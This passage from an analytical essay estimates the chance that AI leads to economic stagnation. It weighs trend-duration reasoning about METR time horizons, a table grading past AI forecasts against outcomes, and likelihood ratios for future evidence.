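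The estimate of stagnation depends about as much on the thresholds as on the evidence. If the productivity threshold were 0.1 points instead of 0.2, the chance of little effect after a plateau might fall from 22 to 12 percent, and the chance of stagnation would be about 2 percent. With a threshold of 0.3 points, those chances might be 35 and 5 percent.

The date has a larger effect, and people who give different chances of stagnation may disagree only about which year they have in mind. Stagnation through the end of 2030 would require a plateau of only four years, and firms would have had little time to reorganise around the AI they already had. A 20 percent chance of the plateau and a 40 percent chance of little effect would then be reasonable, which gives an 8 percent chance of stagnation. By 2046, researchers would have had twenty years to find a new method and firms would have had twenty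 years to adopt the old ones, so the chance is probably below 1 percent.

### How long trends last

A different way to estimate the chance of a plateau is to ignore everything about AI except how long it has been improving. Suppose that a trend has lasted n years and that we are equally likely to be at any point in its life. It will end within the next k years only if at least n/(n + k) of its life is already over, and the chance of that is

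k/(n + k)

METR's time horizons have grown roughly exponentially for about seven years, since 2019. The chance that the trend ends within four years is therefore 4/(7 + 4), or 36 percent, which is a reason for caution about extending it to 2030.

The rule is crude, and its result depends heavily on when the trend began. If it began in 2012, with the breakthrough in image recognition, the chance is 4 in 18, or 22 percent. If we count only the faster growth of roughly the last three years, the chance is 4 in 7, or 57 percent. The rule also leaves out specific knowledge about AI, such as that spending on it cannot keep growing at its present rate for much longer.

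A trend can also end without AI stalling. Growth might halve, and AI would still improve quickly by the standards of most technologies. METR might run out of tasks hard enough to measure AI's progress. The trend might even end because progress speeds up, as METR researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). A software project that would take one person a year is usually a collection of jobs that take a few weeks each. An AI that could reliably do 80-hour jobs might therefore handle projects of almost any length by dividing them up, and its measured horizon would rise sharply. Cotra doubts that this would work fully, because people on a long project also need to understand how its parts fit together.

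In most of the remaining cases, the trend would end too late to leave AI near its present level. Even at the slower average rate since 2019, the horizon would grow more than 150-fold in four years. A plateau near the present level would require the trend to end within a year or two. Under the rule, the chance of that is 1 in 8 for one year and 2 in 9 for two. If half of those endings were slowdowns, accelerations or measurement failures rather than plateaus, the chance of a plateau would be 6 to 11 percent. The rule therefore supports the bottom of the 10 to 20 percent range, or slightly less. Investors' nervousness in late 2026 and growing political support for slowing AI down are reasons for a higher estimate.

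### Whose forecasts came true

In October, Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with what different groups had expected (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had come closer but still expected it to be slower than it was, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when those leaders said something would happen in six months, it was safer to expect it in six to 18 months.

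Epoch AI, working with two other forecasting groups, reviewed predictions that 421 people had made about 2025. These forecasters predicted test scores more accurately than the people in Todd's comparison, but still badly underestimated revenue. The table combines results from both reviews.

| Forecast | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, end of 2025 (median of the 421) | 40% | 41% |
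| Score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September |
| Score on a coding test, SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 (median of the 421) | 88% | 81% |
| Score on a hacking test, Cybench, end of 2025 (median of the 421) | 62% | 82% |
| Year AI solves a maths problem like the Millennium problems (over 1,000 AI researchers, 2024) | 2054 | 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 (median of the 421) | $16 billion | $30 billion |
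| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Work done with AI's help, end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 4% | 5.7% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem, end of 2025 (median of the 421) | 2% | 0.6% |

Part of the error in forecasts of 2025 revenue came from an outdated starting figure. Epoch AI calculates that even with the correct figure, forecasters who expected revenue to triple would still have predicted only $19 billion. Cotra also underestimated revenue, predicting about $17 billion, though she slightly overestimated most test scores. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually rapid progress, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

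Older forecasts often erred in the other direction. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that computers would replace radiologists within five years, but the profession is still growing. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes Hinton explaining that cheaper readings led hospitals to order more scans. He had also based his idea of the job on a former student who interpreted scans all day and never talked to anyone. He was closer to the truth about the machines, since regulators have approved about a hundred AI systems for reading scans.

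Forecasts of driverless cars went wrong in a similar way. In 2016 Ford promised a fully driverless car in commercial use by 2021, and in 2019 Elon Musk expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road within about a year. Neither happened. Driving well on most roads proved much easier than driving safely on all of them. People now ride in Waymo's robotaxis, so the forecasts were wrong about the date and the scale but right that the technology would work.

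Optimistic forecasts did even worse in the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Of the five settled forecasts it counts, four were too optimistic and one, an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, came true. But the site chooses the "loudest public predictions", which are likely to be the most extreme. One of the four failures was the claim that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025. AI was writing most code by 2026, so that forecast was too early rather than baseless, and an error of a year or two hardly affects how probable stagnation is.

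Some judgements about past forecasts are themselves forecasts. In 2020 Cotra estimated that human-level AI would probably arrive in the 2050s, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that estimate to be about twenty years too late. That judgement may be right, but nobody can check it until human-level AI exists.

### What the record implies about productivity

The forecasters in the table badly underestimated AI's performance in mathematics and its revenue, and underestimated its use at work by less, but most of them did not underestimate its effect on the economy. Todd notes that most forecasters, Todd included, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. Those who have been wrong about the economy mostly expected rapid change. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, accepts that the optimists were right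 about capability and asks where the growth and the job losses are.

The record is therefore a good reason to lower the estimated chance of a plateau, but a weak reason to lower the estimated chance that AI would have little effect after one. Suppose someone starts with a 20 percent chance of a plateau and a 20 percent chance of little effect if one happens, which makes stagnation 4 percent likely. If they cut the chance of a plateau to 12 percent because of the record, the chance of stagnation falls to about 2.4 percent. Halving the chance of little effect as well would lower it to 1.2 percent, but the productivity figures don't yet support that, and growing revenue supports only a small cut.

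Even for capability, the forecasting record covers less than two years of one boom. The low forecasts show that AI has been improving faster than expected, but they cannot show how long that will last. Forecasters who expected house prices to keep rising were right every year until 2006, and their success gave no warning of the crash.

### Reasons for a higher or lower figure

The best argument for a higher figure is that the calculation could be wrong. The 3 percent estimate is sound only if the table includes the important causes and the guesses about them are reasonable. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the reasoning is badly mistaken, and that stagnation would be 20 percent likely if so. The combined estimate is then 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 20, or 4.7 percent. Less trust in the reasoning would raise the estimate, but with the same 20 percent figure, the chance of a bad mistake would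 have to be more than about 40 percent for the estimate to pass 10 percent.

Enthusiasts may also be more likely to answer surveys about AI. Epoch AI's 421 forecasters came mostly from social media and a newsletter about AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and 147 (3 percent) completed the survey. It took eight hours, which may have deterred people who think AI is a passing fashion. But enthusiasm seems to have made little difference to the answers. The economists and the AI specialists gave almost the same probability to moderate or rapid progress, and Epoch AI's forecasters predicted test scores about equally well whether they expected human-level AI early or late.

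Commercial interest is a better reason to discount company leaders. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, argues that people who warned of imminent human-level AI gave the companies free publicity and helped make them rich. This may well be true, but ignoring every forecast by a company leader would barely change the estimate here. The economists and superforecasters were paid by the hour and had no product to sell. Sceptics also make mistakes. When the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted the advances in mathematics in July 2025, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd.

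There are also good arguments for a figure below 3 percent. One Federal Reserve analysis suggests that AI already adds 0.25 to 0.5 points to productivity growth. That is above the stagnation line, and most firms have barely begun to use AI. A plateau would have to affect every leading developer in the United States and China at once and last for ten years. AI might also soon take over much of AI research. In February Cotra estimated about a 10 percent chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026, and thought it much more likely over the following three to five years. Full automation would make a plateau near the present level very hard to imagine.

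With a 5 percent chance of a plateau and a 10 percent chance of little effect, stagnation would be only 0.5 percent likely. That seems too low. AI research has had two long winters, and the current boom depends on enormous spending that has not yet clearly raised measured productivity. About 3 percent is a reasonable central estimate, and anything from 1 to 6 percent is easy to defend.

### What should change the estimate

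How far new evidence should move the estimate depends on how much more likely that evidence is if AI is stagnating than if it isn't. A probability of 3 percent means odds of 3 to 97. An event that is four times as likely under stagnation as otherwise raises the odds to 12 to 97, a probability of 11 percent. The ratios in this table are rough, but they show which events would be informative.

| Observation | How likely under stagnation, compared with otherwise | 3% becomes |
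|---|---|---|
| No developer releases a clearly better model for a year | 5 times | 13% |
| People use AI in less than 8% of working hours at the end of 2028 | 4 times | 11% |
| The leading AI companies' combined revenue falls for a year | 3 times | 8% |
| A disaster leads large countries to withdraw existing models | 3 times | 8% |
| Models still judge research proposals no better than chance at the end of 2028 | 1.5 times | 4% |
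| Productivity grows at its usual rate for two more years | 1.2 times | 3.6% |
| AI sets more records in mathematics and coding | 0.8 times | 2.4% |
| AI completes half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index | a third | 1% |
| The 80% horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks rises from 16 minutes to 4 hours | a third | 1% |
| People use AI in at least 12% of working hours at the end of 2028 | a third | 1% |
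| Output per hour grows by 3% or more for two years, fastest where firms use AI most | a tenth | 0.3% |

More records in mathematics or two more years of ordinary productivity growth would not change the estimate much, because most forecasters already expect both. Working hours, which researchers already measure, are more informative.

Multiplying the ratios for events with the same cause would overstate the evidence. If AI companies' revenue fell for a year, they would probably also release fewer new models, so seeing both would be only slightly stronger evidence than seeing one. Even if it became certain that AI models would not improve for the next ten years, the chance of stagnation would rise only to about 22 percent, because firms could still make much more use of the existing models.
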